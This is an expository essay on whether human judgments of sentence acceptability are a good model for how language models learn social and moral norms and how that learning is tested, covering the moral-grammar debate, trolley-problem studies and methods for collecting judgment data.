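# Grammatical acceptability judgments as a model for how AI learns and is tested on social norms

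## Background: judging sentences and judging conduct

An acceptability judgment is a speaker's verdict on how natural a sentence sounds. English speakers accept "The key to the cabinets is on the table" without thinking about it. If "is" becomes "are", most who are paying attention feel that something is slightly wrong. People judge conduct in much the same way. Hardly anyone has to work out that laughing is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral, an example from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*.

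Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of grammar from text. They also answer questions about manners and morals, and increasingly act in settings where both matter. Linguists have long drawn conclusions from people's judgments of sentences, and they have adapted their methods to language models. Whether grammar is a good guide to how models learn social norms, and to how researchers should test that learning, depends on how closely judgments of sentences resemble judgments of conduct.

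### What the judgments share

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) describe everyday norms as mostly unwritten, dependent on context, and judged largely by intuition. A linguist could say nearly the same of grammar. Judgments of conduct also come in degrees. In the survey data that Strimling and colleagues used, 555 Americans rated everyday behaviours from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading averaged 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. Sentences similarly range from plainly acceptable to slightly odd to clearly unacceptable.

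Context affects judgments of both sentences and conduct, though not equally. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews experiments in which a preceding passage of text moved people's ratings toward the middle of the scale, raising those of poor sentences and lowering those of good ones. A change of situation can reverse a judgment of conduct. According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), people all over the world consider headphones wrong at a funeral and fine on a walk down the street, and appropriateness varied more between situations than between cultures.

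Speakers can state some grammatical rules more easily than others. Many learned at school that the verb must match its subject ("key") and not the nearest noun ("cabinets"), but far fewer can say why "a big red car" sounds better than "a red big car". With conduct, people can usually give some reason for their judgment. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations. They asked some participants whether a person who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate, or that it lacked sense. Across situations, the more often people chose "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the lower the behaviour's rating (a correlation of −0.95).

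So people can readily give reasons for their judgments of conduct but not for their judgments of word order, which makes the parallel looser than it first appears. These reasons still fall short of rules. A newcomer who learns that one must not be inconsiderate still has to learn that loud laughter counts as inconsiderate in a library, and people seem to judge that with the same case-by-case sense as before. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the survey researchers' account for general readers, has a section on "A Global Grammar of Everyday Norms", so they evidently saw the likeness to language too. Philosophers and psychologists had made the comparison long before.

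### Grammaticality, acceptability and their counterparts in conduct

A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of a language. Linguists cannot observe this directly, so they infer it from acceptability, which is how natural the sentence seems to a speaker, usually given as a rating. Lappin makes this distinction and leaves open whether grammaticality, like acceptability, comes in degrees.

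Readers sometimes reject grammatical sentences and accept ungrammatical ones. "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed" follows the rules of English and means that the man fed the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. Most readers reject it because they lose track of who did what. "The key to the cabinets are rusty" breaks the agreement rule, but readers can miss the error, an effect that Paspali and Marinis (2020), in *Gender Agreement Attraction in Greek Comprehension*, describe as an illusion of grammaticality. Speakers also make this error. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, describe the standard experiment, in which participants complete a sentence that begins with a phrase such as "The key to the cabinets". They make more agreement errors when the phrase ends in "cabinets" than when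 it ends in "cabinet".

Linguists explain such cases by distinguishing competence, a person's unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under the limits of memory, attention and time. On this view, a speaker who says "the key to the cabinets are" knows the rule and has slipped. Many who study everyday language dislike the distinction, partly because it lets a theorist attribute any inconvenient observation to performance. It still has a counterpart in conduct. A mourner who gets the giggles at a graveside usually knows that laughter is out of place there.

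A social norm is a group's shared standard for conduct, including etiquette and other conventions. Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011) surveyed 33 nations for *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* and told respondents that social norms are "standards for behavior that are generally unwritten". Appropriateness is how fitting people judge a behaviour to be in a given situation. Like acceptability, it is usually given as a rating.

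It is less clear what corresponds to grammaticality in judgments of conduct. A linguist treats a sentence's average rating as evidence about a rule, and may decide that the raters were misled, as with the cat and the dog. The 90-society survey measures a society's norm for a behaviour by the average of its members' ratings, which leaves little room for the raters to be collectively mistaken about their own norm.

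A moral norm is a standard for conduct that people treat as binding whatever the local rules or authorities say. A bereaved family could make it acceptable to laugh at a funeral by asking guests to wear party clothes and tell jokes, but it could not make it acceptable to steal from the other guests' coats. The boundary between the two kinds of norm is not sharp. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues distinguish everyday norms from morally contentious issues such as abortion, but they also found that a society's moral priorities partly explain its everyday norms. Societies that put individual care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity tended to be more permissive overall, but stricter about behaviour that bothers other people.

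### Minimal pairs

"The key to the cabinets is" and "The key to the cabinets are" form a minimal pair, two items that differ in only one respect, so a researcher can attribute any difference in judgment to it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, define a minimal pair of sentences more strictly, as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that very probably conveys the same message and differs by a single error.

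The pair about laughter keeps the behaviour the same and changes the surroundings, unlike the sentence pair, which changes only the verb. Weeping and laughing at the same funeral would be a closer match. The laughter pair is also much less minimal than it looks, because moving from a party to a funeral changes the music, the clothes, the company and everyone's mood together. If a person or a model judges the two cases differently, the pair alone is not enough to tell which change was responsible.

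### How a language model learns, and what its probabilities measure

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers first split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The key to the cabinets" it might give "is" a probability of 0.10 and "are" 0.04 (the figures are invented). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step throughout the text, trillions of times for the largest models.

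Nobody marks sentences as right or wrong in this process. As Arehalli and Linzen point out, the model learns only the properties of language that help with prediction. Subject-verb agreement is one, since a system that tracks the subject will predict verbs better. Norms may be another, because stories, advice columns and complaints are presumably easier to predict for a system that has some representation of how people are expected to behave at funerals and what others think of those who do not.

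String probability is the probability that a model assigns to a whole sequence of words. It is the product of the step-by-step predictions:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here the vertical bar means "given". Every further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long strings score lower than short ones whatever their quality. Perplexity corrects for length:

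perplexity = P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a string. The string's probability is the product, 1/64, and its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same perplexity it would have if every token were a choice among four equally likely options. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the model.

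A less surprising text is not necessarily better. Lappin reports a comparison of stories that people and models wrote about the same film clips. Measured with the model Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.58 and the other models' stories between 3.12 and 4.31, but the human stories scored higher for coherence. String probability also differs from grammaticality. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable string when he coined it in the 1950s, yet speakers sense that it is well formed and that the same words in reverse order are not. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the faulty "The moon emerge". Their explanation is that string probability reflects the message as well as the grammar, and people on Earth seldom mention several moons. Minimal pairs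 are useful because the two strings convey nearly the same message, so any difference in probability is mostly due to grammar.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, typically on examples of good answers and on people's preferences among answers. Researchers can test either kind by reading the probabilities it assigns to strings, if they have access to them. A prompted judgment, which is a model's answer when asked in words to rate, choose or classify, requires a model that follows requests.

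In one experiment in Lappin's review, researchers asked several models to rate sentences and compared the answers with human ratings. The best models' correlations were between 0.84 and 0.89, while LLaVA-1.5's was only 0.39, which Lappin attributes to its lack of training in following prompts. But the probabilities that the open models, including LLaVA, assigned to the same sentences correlated well with the human ratings. LLaVA's low score therefore reflects its ability to answer the request more than its grasp of sentences.

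### Three questions

The same kind of learning may explain both abilities, because neither grammar nor manners come mainly from rulebooks and both leave traces throughout ordinary writing. Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 estimated average American ratings more accurately than any of the 555 participants did, and they take this as evidence that a system can learn norms from language alone. But a training corpus gives direct examples of sentences and only descriptions of conduct, and people choose what to describe. Norms may also be learned less evenly, as Eriksson and colleagues found that newer models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Instruction-tuned models complicate the comparison further, since their developers may have trained them directly on how to talk about right and wrong.

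Tests that work for grammar may not work for conduct. For grammar, most researchers compare probabilities within minimal pairs, which separates grammar from message. The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that they do this because asking a model outright for a verdict makes demands unrelated to grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Probabilities are harder to interpret for conduct because they may reflect how newsworthy an act is as well as whether people approve of it. People rarely bother to write that somebody did not laugh at a funeral, so a sentence about laughter there might be fairly probable because the event is shocking enough to report.

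Finally, competent judges' verdicts come close to settling what is correct in grammar. An individual can misjudge a sentence, but if the speakers of a language consistently accept a construction, on reflection and in their own speech, it is hard to see what could make it wrong in that language. Much the same seems true of table manners, but it is much less plausible for moral norms, since a whole society can approve of slavery. Gelfand and colleagues close their study with a remark of Herodotus that every people, if asked to choose the best customs in the world, would choose its own. A survey can establish what each people would choose, and a model may learn to predict the result, but neither shows which of them, if any, has chosen well.

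The answers can differ between questions, and the same question can have different answers for etiquette and morality. Someone may believe, without contradiction, that models learn etiquette from text much as they learn grammatical agreement, that researchers still need other tests for etiquette, and that no average of ratings could have made slavery right.

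## The comparison of morality with grammar in philosophy and psychology

In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls compared the sense of justice to a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. A linguist collects speakers' judgments of sentences and looks for principles that would sort the sentences as the speakers do. Rawls thought that a moral philosopher could treat judgments of justice the same way, and should expect the principles to go well beyond everyday precepts and to the point that they might require "fairly sophisticated mathematics".

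Rawls set aside judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened or stand to gain, much as a linguist sets aside slips of the tongue. He also let the principles correct the judgments, a process he called reflective equilibrium.

Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, took Rawls to mean that people have unconscious moral principles. The philosopher Ron Mallon, in a commentary on their chapter, doubts this interpretation. A quadratic equation can predict where a good fielder will stand to catch a ball, but the fielder need not solve it. Mallon thinks Rawls wanted principles that predict moral judgments in the same way, without necessarily describing how people reach them. Rawls's own theory rests on an imagined agreement about the principles of a just society, and he is unlikely to have thought that people consult it when they make everyday moral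 judgments.

Most of those who later took up the comparison made the bolder claim, including the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Susan Dwyer, the legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser. Their hypothesis of a moral grammar holds that moral judgment rests on unconscious rules comparable to those of a native language, and that people are born with at least part of the basis for them. The method of testing principles against judgments about cases is older than linguistics. As Stich (2006) recalls, Socrates rejected a definition of justice because it gave the wrong result for a man who, while out of his mind, asks a friend to return his weapons. Stich adds that Socrates and Rawls both assumed that an integrated body of information lies behind such judgments. A jumble of habits and feelings might also produce them.

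### From a scenario to a verdict

Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) develops the hypothesis at book length. A listener can apply the agreement rule to "The key to the cabinets is on the table" only after working out that "key" is the subject. On Mikhail's account, people must likewise work out who did what, what resulted and what the person doing it intended before they can apply a moral rule such as "Do not harm people on purpose" to a story. Martin's *Against the Linguistic Analogy* (2012) describes the model as two sets of rules. Conversion rules turn a scenario into a structural description, a mental representation of its acts and omissions. Deontic rules about what is forbidden, permissible or obligatory then apply to that description.

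To make the conversion, a person who hears the story puts the events in order, works out which caused which, and marks their effects as good or bad for the people concerned. The person then infers what the agent intended, separating the agent's goal from the means to it and from any side effects that the agent foresaw but did not aim at.

Two trolley cases from the survey that Hauser and colleagues ran show why the last step matters. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five men, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it round a loop of side track. Ned's loop has a heavy man on it, whose body would slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. Oscar's loop has a heavy object on it that would do the same, but a man is standing in front of the object. The structural descriptions differ:

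Ned: throws switch → trolley turns → trolley hits man → trolley slows → five escape

Oscar: throws switch → trolley turns → trolley hits object → trolley slows → five escape (and the trolley kills the man on its way to the object)

In each case, one man dies and five live. But if the man were not there, Ned's plan would fail and Oscar's would work just as well. Hitting the man is therefore a means for Ned and a side effect for Oscar. The principle of double effect, an old rule in moral philosophy, roughly allows an act that harms someone if the harm is only a side effect and the good outweighs it, but not if the harm is the agent's means. So it permits Oscar to throw the switch but not Ned. Neither "killing is wrong" nor "save as many as possible" distinguishes the two cases.

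### The argument from children

The case for an innate basis for morality follows Noam Chomsky's argument about language. English-speaking children learn to shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser, Young and Cushman's 2006 draft of *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* gives this example and notes that nobody teaches children the exception. If children's experience is too limited for them to learn the rule, some of their knowledge of it must be innate. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and language models have since reopened the debate about it.

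Mikhail argues that children's moral judgments similarly go beyond what they have been taught. Children acquire a moral sense quickly and easily, and can soon judge acts they have never seen or heard of, though few parents explain the difference between a means and a side effect. Mikhail infers that children have an innate program for acquiring a moral grammar. As Martin points out, this inference depends on the claim that adults have such a grammar, since otherwise children would have no moral grammar to acquire.

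Dwyer's version concerns the difference between moral rules and conventions. Children begin to treat the two differently between the ages of two and three, even though their parents punish breaches of both and do not state the distinction.

### What people judge and what they can explain

Hauser and colleagues tested adults on a website called the Moral Sense Test. More than 30,000 people from 120 countries visited it in its first year, 2003 to 2004. About 5,000 of them, mostly from English-speaking countries, answered four trolley problems and a control question with no real dilemma, about giving patients a free and beneficial drug. The researchers analysed only the first dilemma each person saw, so that a wish to be consistent could not affect the answers.

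Besides Ned and Oscar, the four cases included Denise, who can turn a trolley away from five people and onto a track with one, and Frank, who can stop a trolley only by shoving a large man off a footbridge into its path. Of the participants, 89% thought it permissible for Denise to act, 72% for Oscar, 55% for Ned and 11% for Frank. The gap between Denise and Frank appeared in every religious, educational, age and national group large enough to test, though it narrowly missed statistical significance among 16 Irish participants.

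The researchers then asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They accepted an explanation as sufficient if it named any real factual difference between the cases and the person claimed to have relied on it. Only 30% gave a sufficient explanation for Denise and Frank, and 13% for Ned and Oscar. Others wrote things like "It was a gut feeling", or appealed to the number of lives in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other. Hauser and colleagues inferred that people reach such verdicts through principles they cannot consciously inspect. In the 2006 draft, they added a small test among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, with stampeding elephants in place of trolleys. Of 15 Hadza, 12 judged as the web users had, and they too failed to give sufficient reasons.

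The results for Denise and Frank are striking, but the two cases differ in many ways, including the shove. The Ned and Oscar cases isolate whether the harm is a means, and there the gap shrinks to 17 percentage points. More than half of the participants accepted what the principle of double effect forbids. If 55% of English speakers accepted "The key to the cabinets are" on reflection, a linguist would wonder whether English had the agreement rule. A defender of the theory can say that other rules compete with this one, or that people misread the story, but must then specify when that happens. Martin argues that the theory also fails to explain broad patterns in moral judgment, such as differences between men and women and partiality toward the young, relatives and members of one's own group.

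People can state some of these principles more easily than others. *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) describes a study of about 300 people with 18 pairs of dilemmas, each pair built to isolate one principle. In 17 pairs people judged as predicted: harm by action was worse than harm by omission, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm with physical contact worse than harm without it. When the researchers asked for reasons, 80% could identify the difference between action and omission, 60% the difference that contact made, and 30% the one between means and side effect. Because most people could identify the action principle, it is not much like the rule about "Joe's". *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (2016) reports the same three principles among Russian and Western participants of both sexes and various ages, with some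 variation in strength. They remain the standard examples, and *Early ethics* (2026), a study of preschool children, lists them as the main principles of universal moral grammar.

In his commentary on the 2008 chapter, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggests that people may explain their moral judgments poorly because they are using quite simple rules, such as that intentional killing is horrible and letting someone die is pretty bad. They know these rules perfectly well, but may have no further principle that justifies them or settles conflicts between them. In that case, their failure to state one is not evidence about the unconscious.

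### Is there a separate moral faculty?

The explanation of the trolley cases depends mostly on working out who intended what. Prinz and Mallon both object that this ability belongs to general intelligence and is not specifically moral. People also distinguish means from side effects when no moral question arises. Somebody who plays loud music to lure the neighbours to a party uses it as a means, but if the same person plays it for pleasure and the neighbours turn up anyway, their arrival is a side effect. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob raised similar doubts in *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal* (2007). They asked whether moral competence is a separate module of the mind, whether it has the hierarchical structure of a grammar, and whether moral diversity comes from settings that each culture fixes. They concluded that concepts from formal grammar are of limited use in studying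 moral judgment, moral development or moral diversity.

In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser and colleagues agree that the analysis of action is general, but they regard the machinery that combines its results into a verdict as specific to morality. They admit that they cannot yet say whether their three principles belong to that machinery or to the general systems that provide its input. This is a large concession, because the survey evidence concerned those principles.

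Evidence from patients might have shown whether moral judgment depends on a separate faculty, since damage to such a faculty should impair moral judgment and leave other abilities intact. Hauser and colleagues describe six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that links emotion to decisions. In hard, emotional dilemmas, these patients were more likely than others to approve of acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five people. They judged like everyone else when the case raised no moral question, when the harm was impersonal, and when the case was emotional but most people agreed about it.

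The 2006 draft also reports on about 80 people with a diagnosis of autism or Asperger's syndrome. Of these, 40% approved of shoving the man off the footbridge, and as a group they did not distinguish Ned from Oscar. Hauser and colleagues suggested that the participants had trouble taking intentions into account and so judged actions by their results. The finding about Ned and Oscar is weak, because the sample gave the researchers only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they were looking for. In both groups of patients, the trouble was with something that contributes to moral judgment, either emotion or the reading of intentions, and no patient was found who had lost moral judgment alone.

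### Emotion

Prinz thinks that emotions constitute moral judgments as well as influencing them. On his account, thinking that stealing is wrong consists of having a lasting disposition to feel angry at thieves and guilty if one steals. In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz (2007) cites an experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at a neutral word such as "often". When the word appeared in a story, they judged the characters more harshly, even characters whom others had described favourably. He also cites a study by James Blair in which psychopaths, who have weak negative emotions, failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

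Hauser and colleagues reply that this account omits the most important step. People get angry at only some acts, so something must determine which ones, and it must use some description of the act. Prinz's disposition would then be what they call the moral faculty. Their argument seems right up to a point, and Prinz agrees that a person has to classify an act before reacting to it. But it does not show that the classifier is innate or has a grammar, since a child could have learned a list of hateful acts at home.

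Simple versions of the emotional theory do not easily explain people's responses to Ned and Oscar. Both men flip a switch without touching anyone, so horror at shoving someone cannot explain why more people object to Ned's action than to Oscar's.

### Parameters

Many linguists have explained the differences between languages by parameters, which are settings with a few fixed options. One parameter determines whether words like "in" and "to" come before the noun, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. A child sets this parameter after hearing a little speech, and thereby learns something about thousands of sentences. Hauser and colleagues proposed that moral systems vary similarly. All societies restrict killing, for instance, but they differ about exceptions, and some have expected a family to kill an adulterous wife. In his Tanner Lectures, *The Seeds of Humanity*, Hauser (2008) went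 further and called the variation between cultures superficial, a selection among options that biology provides.

It is hard to say what the switches are. Prinz points out in his commentary that societies have allowed harm to animals, children, criminals, women, outsiders, the old and boys undergoing initiation, ranging from brief pain to death. Assigning a switch to each of these would only list the differences. Political disagreements are also hard to describe with switches. People who argue about welfare payments are weighing equality against desert, which does not look like one principle with two settings.

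Hauser and colleagues named no clear parameter in their reply. Their closest example was an evolved bias against sex with close relatives, which local culture can adjust to some extent. Rex and Abrantes (*Moral Nativism: Some Controversies*, 2016) reviewed the dispute and found little evidence that moral judgments follow the model of principles and parameters. They did think that how easily people learn moral rules suggests the brain is somewhat prepared to learn them. This claim is much weaker and more plausible than the claim that people have an innate moral grammar.

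### Teaching

Adults rarely correct children's grammar but often correct their behaviour. Prinz argues that this undercuts the poverty of the stimulus argument for morality, because adults scold, punish and withdraw affection, and children come to feel bad about the acts in question. Children also copy their parents' anger at other people, so they can learn that murder is wrong without having committed it. Against Dwyer, Prinz cites studies showing that parents tend to assert their power and mention rights when a child breaks a moral rule, but to reason about social order when the child breaks a convention. At a party with four toddlers, he noticed that parents angrily demanded apologies for harm but never got angry over manners. Parents' anger therefore gives children a good clue to which rules are moral and which are conventional.

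Sterelny (2010), in *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response*, accepts that moral thinking develops reliably in children and is probably an adaptation. He attributes this reliability to the way adults organise the environment in which the next generation learns. He also objects that a theory of fast, unconscious modules does not plausibly explain explicit moral judgment, in which people state a view and argue about it.

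Hauser and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They granted that people reason consciously about unfamiliar questions such as stem cell research, and that a moral principle may start to guide conduct once somebody has uncovered it. They noted that grammar is different, since even distinguished linguists do not consult their theories when they speak. On whether moral learning resembles learning a first language, they observed that nobody had systematically compared how people acquire a first and a second morality. That was a fair answer to Prinz, who had only anecdotes to suggest that people acquire both in similar ways, but it leaves their own view without evidence too.

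### Learning a rule from a few examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols agrees with Mikhail that people's moral rules make fine distinctions, but denies that people need an innate moral grammar to learn them. Mallon reports Nichols's earlier suggestion that double effect might result from two systems acting together, one that weighs outcomes and one that responds to prohibitions. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that learners can infer the scope of a rule from little evidence by ordinary statistical reasoning.

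Suppose a child sees adults object to several acts of dropping litter. The rule might be narrow ("do not drop litter") or broad ("do not let litter lie on the floor"), and every example fits both. Let the narrow rule cover ten possible offences, all of them ways of dropping litter, and the broad rule cover those ten plus ten ways of walking past it. If the examples are a random sample of offences, each one has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. After *n* examples of dropping, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

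(1/10)ⁿ ÷ (1/20)ⁿ = 2ⁿ

Five examples favour the narrower rule, which forbids littering but allows walking past litter, by 32 to 1. Nobody has told the child that walking past litter is allowed, but the child can infer it because somebody would probably have complained by now if it were an offence. Nichols and his colleagues taught adults unfamiliar rules through examples and found that they generalised in about this way.

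This answers much of the argument from children, since it shows how a learner could acquire the distinction between doing and allowing without instruction. The child must already be able to think of both rules and to see that dropping litter is a different kind of thing from ignoring it, but that may require only the general understanding of action that all sides accept.

### A learner with text and no moral faculty

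The moral grammar hypothesis implies that a general-purpose learner with a child's experience should miss distinctions that children make. But a language model trains on far more words than any child hears. Most of them come from people who already had whatever moral faculty humans have, and they include decades of philosophy about trolleys. A model's correct verdict on Ned and Oscar would therefore prove little. A stronger test would use new stories with the same causal structure but none of the familiar details, where the hypothesis predicts that a learner that had absorbed only verdicts should do badly.

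On Prinz's theory, an AI that learns from text could give excellent verdicts, but without emotions it would not be making moral judgments. Prinz quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's remark that psychopaths "say the words, but they cannot understand". If the AI failed to separate morals from manners, that would fit the comparison with psychopaths, but success would not refute it, because writing may carry enough traces of emotion to teach the difference. Heyes (2019) argues in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that a novice can learn morality from people who give no instruction but reveal their values through emotional behaviour and choice of words. An AI that learns from text has access to at least their choice of words.

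If Sterelny is right, how well an AI can learn norms from text depends largely on how much writing preserves of the environment that adults arrange for children. Fables, sermons and advice columns preserve some of it, but not direct correction, such as an adult taking a snatched toy away from a child. His view suggests that an AI trained on text would best learn the norms that people have stated explicitly.

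Nichols's account is the most hopeful for AI, since it holds that learning a norm requires only examples, suitable concepts and sound inference. It also suggests where a system that learns from text would go wrong. The litter calculation assumed a random sample of offences, which writers do not provide. Newspapers report murders more readily than broken promises, and novelists choose betrayals that make a plot. A system that treated these examples as a random sample would probably misjudge the scope of some rules, and a researcher could predict the direction of the errors by counting the examples.

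## How people's judgments are collected

Hauser and colleagues presented their trolley cases to thousands of people online, whereas linguists traditionally asked only a few people, often other linguists. Schütze and Sprouse describe the usual informal method in *Judgment Data*: fewer than ten speakers call a few sentences acceptable, unacceptable or marginal, and the linguist does little statistical analysis. Critics worry that linguists judge sentences the way their theories predict. Defenders reply that linguists, like wine tasters, notice differences that untrained people miss. Partly because of this dispute, more linguists now run formal experiments with ordinary speakers.

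### Asking about sentences

Participants in these experiments often imagine that a friend has said each sentence, and judge whether it would make the friend sound like a native speaker. They should ignore grammar rules taught in school and whether the sentence is true or likely. Asking whether they understand the sentence would not help, since everybody understands "What did he wanted?" even though it is ungrammatical.

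In a forced-choice task, participants see two sentences and pick the more acceptable one. This is the most sensitive way to detect a difference in acceptability, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the difference is and does not show whether both sentences are good or both are bad. In a rating task, participants score one sentence at a time, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, which places every sentence on a common scale.

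Magnitude estimation comes from research on sensations such as loudness. The experimenter assigns a reference sentence the value 100, and participants give 200 to a sentence that seems twice as acceptable. Linguists hoped that this would allow finer measurement, but Sprouse found that people cannot make such ratio judgments about sentences, perhaps because acceptability has no zero point. They seem to treat the task as a rating scale with no upper limit, and their answers vary more than ordinary ratings without providing more information.

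The choice of task affects how many people a study needs. Schütze and Sprouse report calculations for 48 contrasts from a syntax textbook. For 95% of these contrasts, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 11 people if it uses forced choice, or 35 if it uses magnitude estimation. Some effects require more people. Linguists had noticed that a sentence like "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed" can sound better without the middle verb, "chased", although leaving it out makes the sentence ungrammatical. A formal experiment with a rating scale failed to find the effect. Sprouse and Almeida later estimated that magnitude estimation would need at least 78 people to detect it reliably, so the experiment may have been too small.

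Linguists usually make claims about constructions, but any single sentence may sound odd because of its words. Experimenters therefore write several versions of each construction with different words, ideally eight or more. They spread these across participants so that nobody sees the same wording in two conditions. They also add unrelated sentences, called fillers, to disguise the study's purpose and encourage people to use the whole scale.

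People still use scales differently. Suppose that Ann rates three sentences 1, 4 and 7, and Ben rates the same three 5, 6 and 7 (the figures are invented). The usual correction turns each rating into a z-score:

z = (rating − that person's mean rating) ÷ that person's standard deviation

Ann's ratings have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3, while Ben's have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting each person's mean from their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1, so Ann and Ben agree perfectly about how the sentences compare.

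This correction is riskier for behaviours than for sentences. It assumes that Ben is just a generous rater, which is reasonable for sentences, but he may really be more tolerant of the behaviours than Ann, and the correction would erase that difference. If Eriksson and colleagues had standardised each society's ratings in this way, they could not have found that some societies are more permissive than others.

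### Checking the linguists

*A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) tested whether ordinary speakers agree with published judgments. The researchers drew about 150 contrasts at random from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* from 2001 to 2010. Each contrast paired a sentence type that a linguist had marked as bad with a similar one that was better. The researchers wrote eight versions of each and recruited 936 people online, a third for each of three tasks: forced choice, a seven-point scale and magnitude estimation.

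The researchers' preferred analysis, which used the forced-choice results, confirmed 95% of the contrasts, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Other combinations of task and statistical test confirmed between 85% and 99%. For two of the eight contrasts that the preferred analysis did not confirm, participants in all three tasks significantly preferred the sentence that the linguist had marked as worse.

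The figure measures agreement, not accuracy. Linguists and the public may disagree about a sentence because the linguists are defending a theory or because the public dislikes an unusual word, and they may agree because the same irrelevant feature misled both. Sprouse and colleagues say that their study cannot show which method is better, but it does show that replacing one with the other would change few of the published contrasts. But they tested only direct judgments of acceptability in English, which make up about half of the English judgments in the journal. The rest include judgments about what a sentence can mean.

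Researchers could check moral philosophers' verdicts about cases in the same way, but a philosopher, unlike a linguist, doesn't have to change a verdict when nearly everyone else disagrees.

### Graded ratings and binary rules

People's ratings of sentences spread over the whole scale, even though a rule such as subject-verb agreement seems to allow only two outcomes. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) studied this in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*. To get sentences of very uneven quality, they took English sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts, and used Google Translate to translate them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back into English. On a scale from 1 to 4, the original version of one sentence about hunting averaged 3.69. The average fell to 3.00 after translation through Spanish, 2.40 through Norwegian, 1.79 through Chinese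 and 1.18 through Japanese.

Averages like these could be graded even if every participant made a yes-or-no judgment, because people might disagree about where to draw the line. Lau and colleagues therefore looked at individuals' ratings on a sliding scale and found many in the middle. To check whether people choose the middle just because it is available, they asked other participants to rate how even or odd 21 numbers were, and how fat or thin the people in 50 pictures were. Participants seldom chose the middle for numbers but often did for body weight, and the sentence ratings looked like those for weight.

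A badly translated sentence may contain several errors, so its rating could reflect how many binary rules it breaks. That explanation works less well for the researchers' other materials, examples from a syntax textbook. Most of these illustrate a single point of grammar, but the ratings were still graded. Some sentences that the textbook marked as ungrammatical scored higher than some it marked as good.

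These experiments show that acceptability is graded, but they do not settle whether grammaticality is. Schütze and Sprouse point to an older finding that people rate some even numbers as better examples than others, though every number is either even or not. A binary grammar could likewise produce graded ratings when combined with memory limits and differences in plausibility. Lau and colleagues accept this possibility, but answer that nobody had yet built a combined theory that predicted ratings as well as their own models, which derive ratings from probabilities.

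Ratings of conduct can be read in the same two ways. If people rate whistling on a bus 4 out of 9 on average, the norm may mildly discourage whistling. Or the norm may flatly forbid annoying other passengers, and the raters may be unsure whether whistling annoys those passengers.

### The grid of behaviours and situations

Psychologists began systematically collecting judgments of everyday conduct in the 1970s. Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 undergraduates to judge how appropriate each of 15 behaviours was in each of 15 situations, which produced a grid of 225 cells. Strimling and colleagues later used the same design with 37 behaviours and about 40 ratings per cell.

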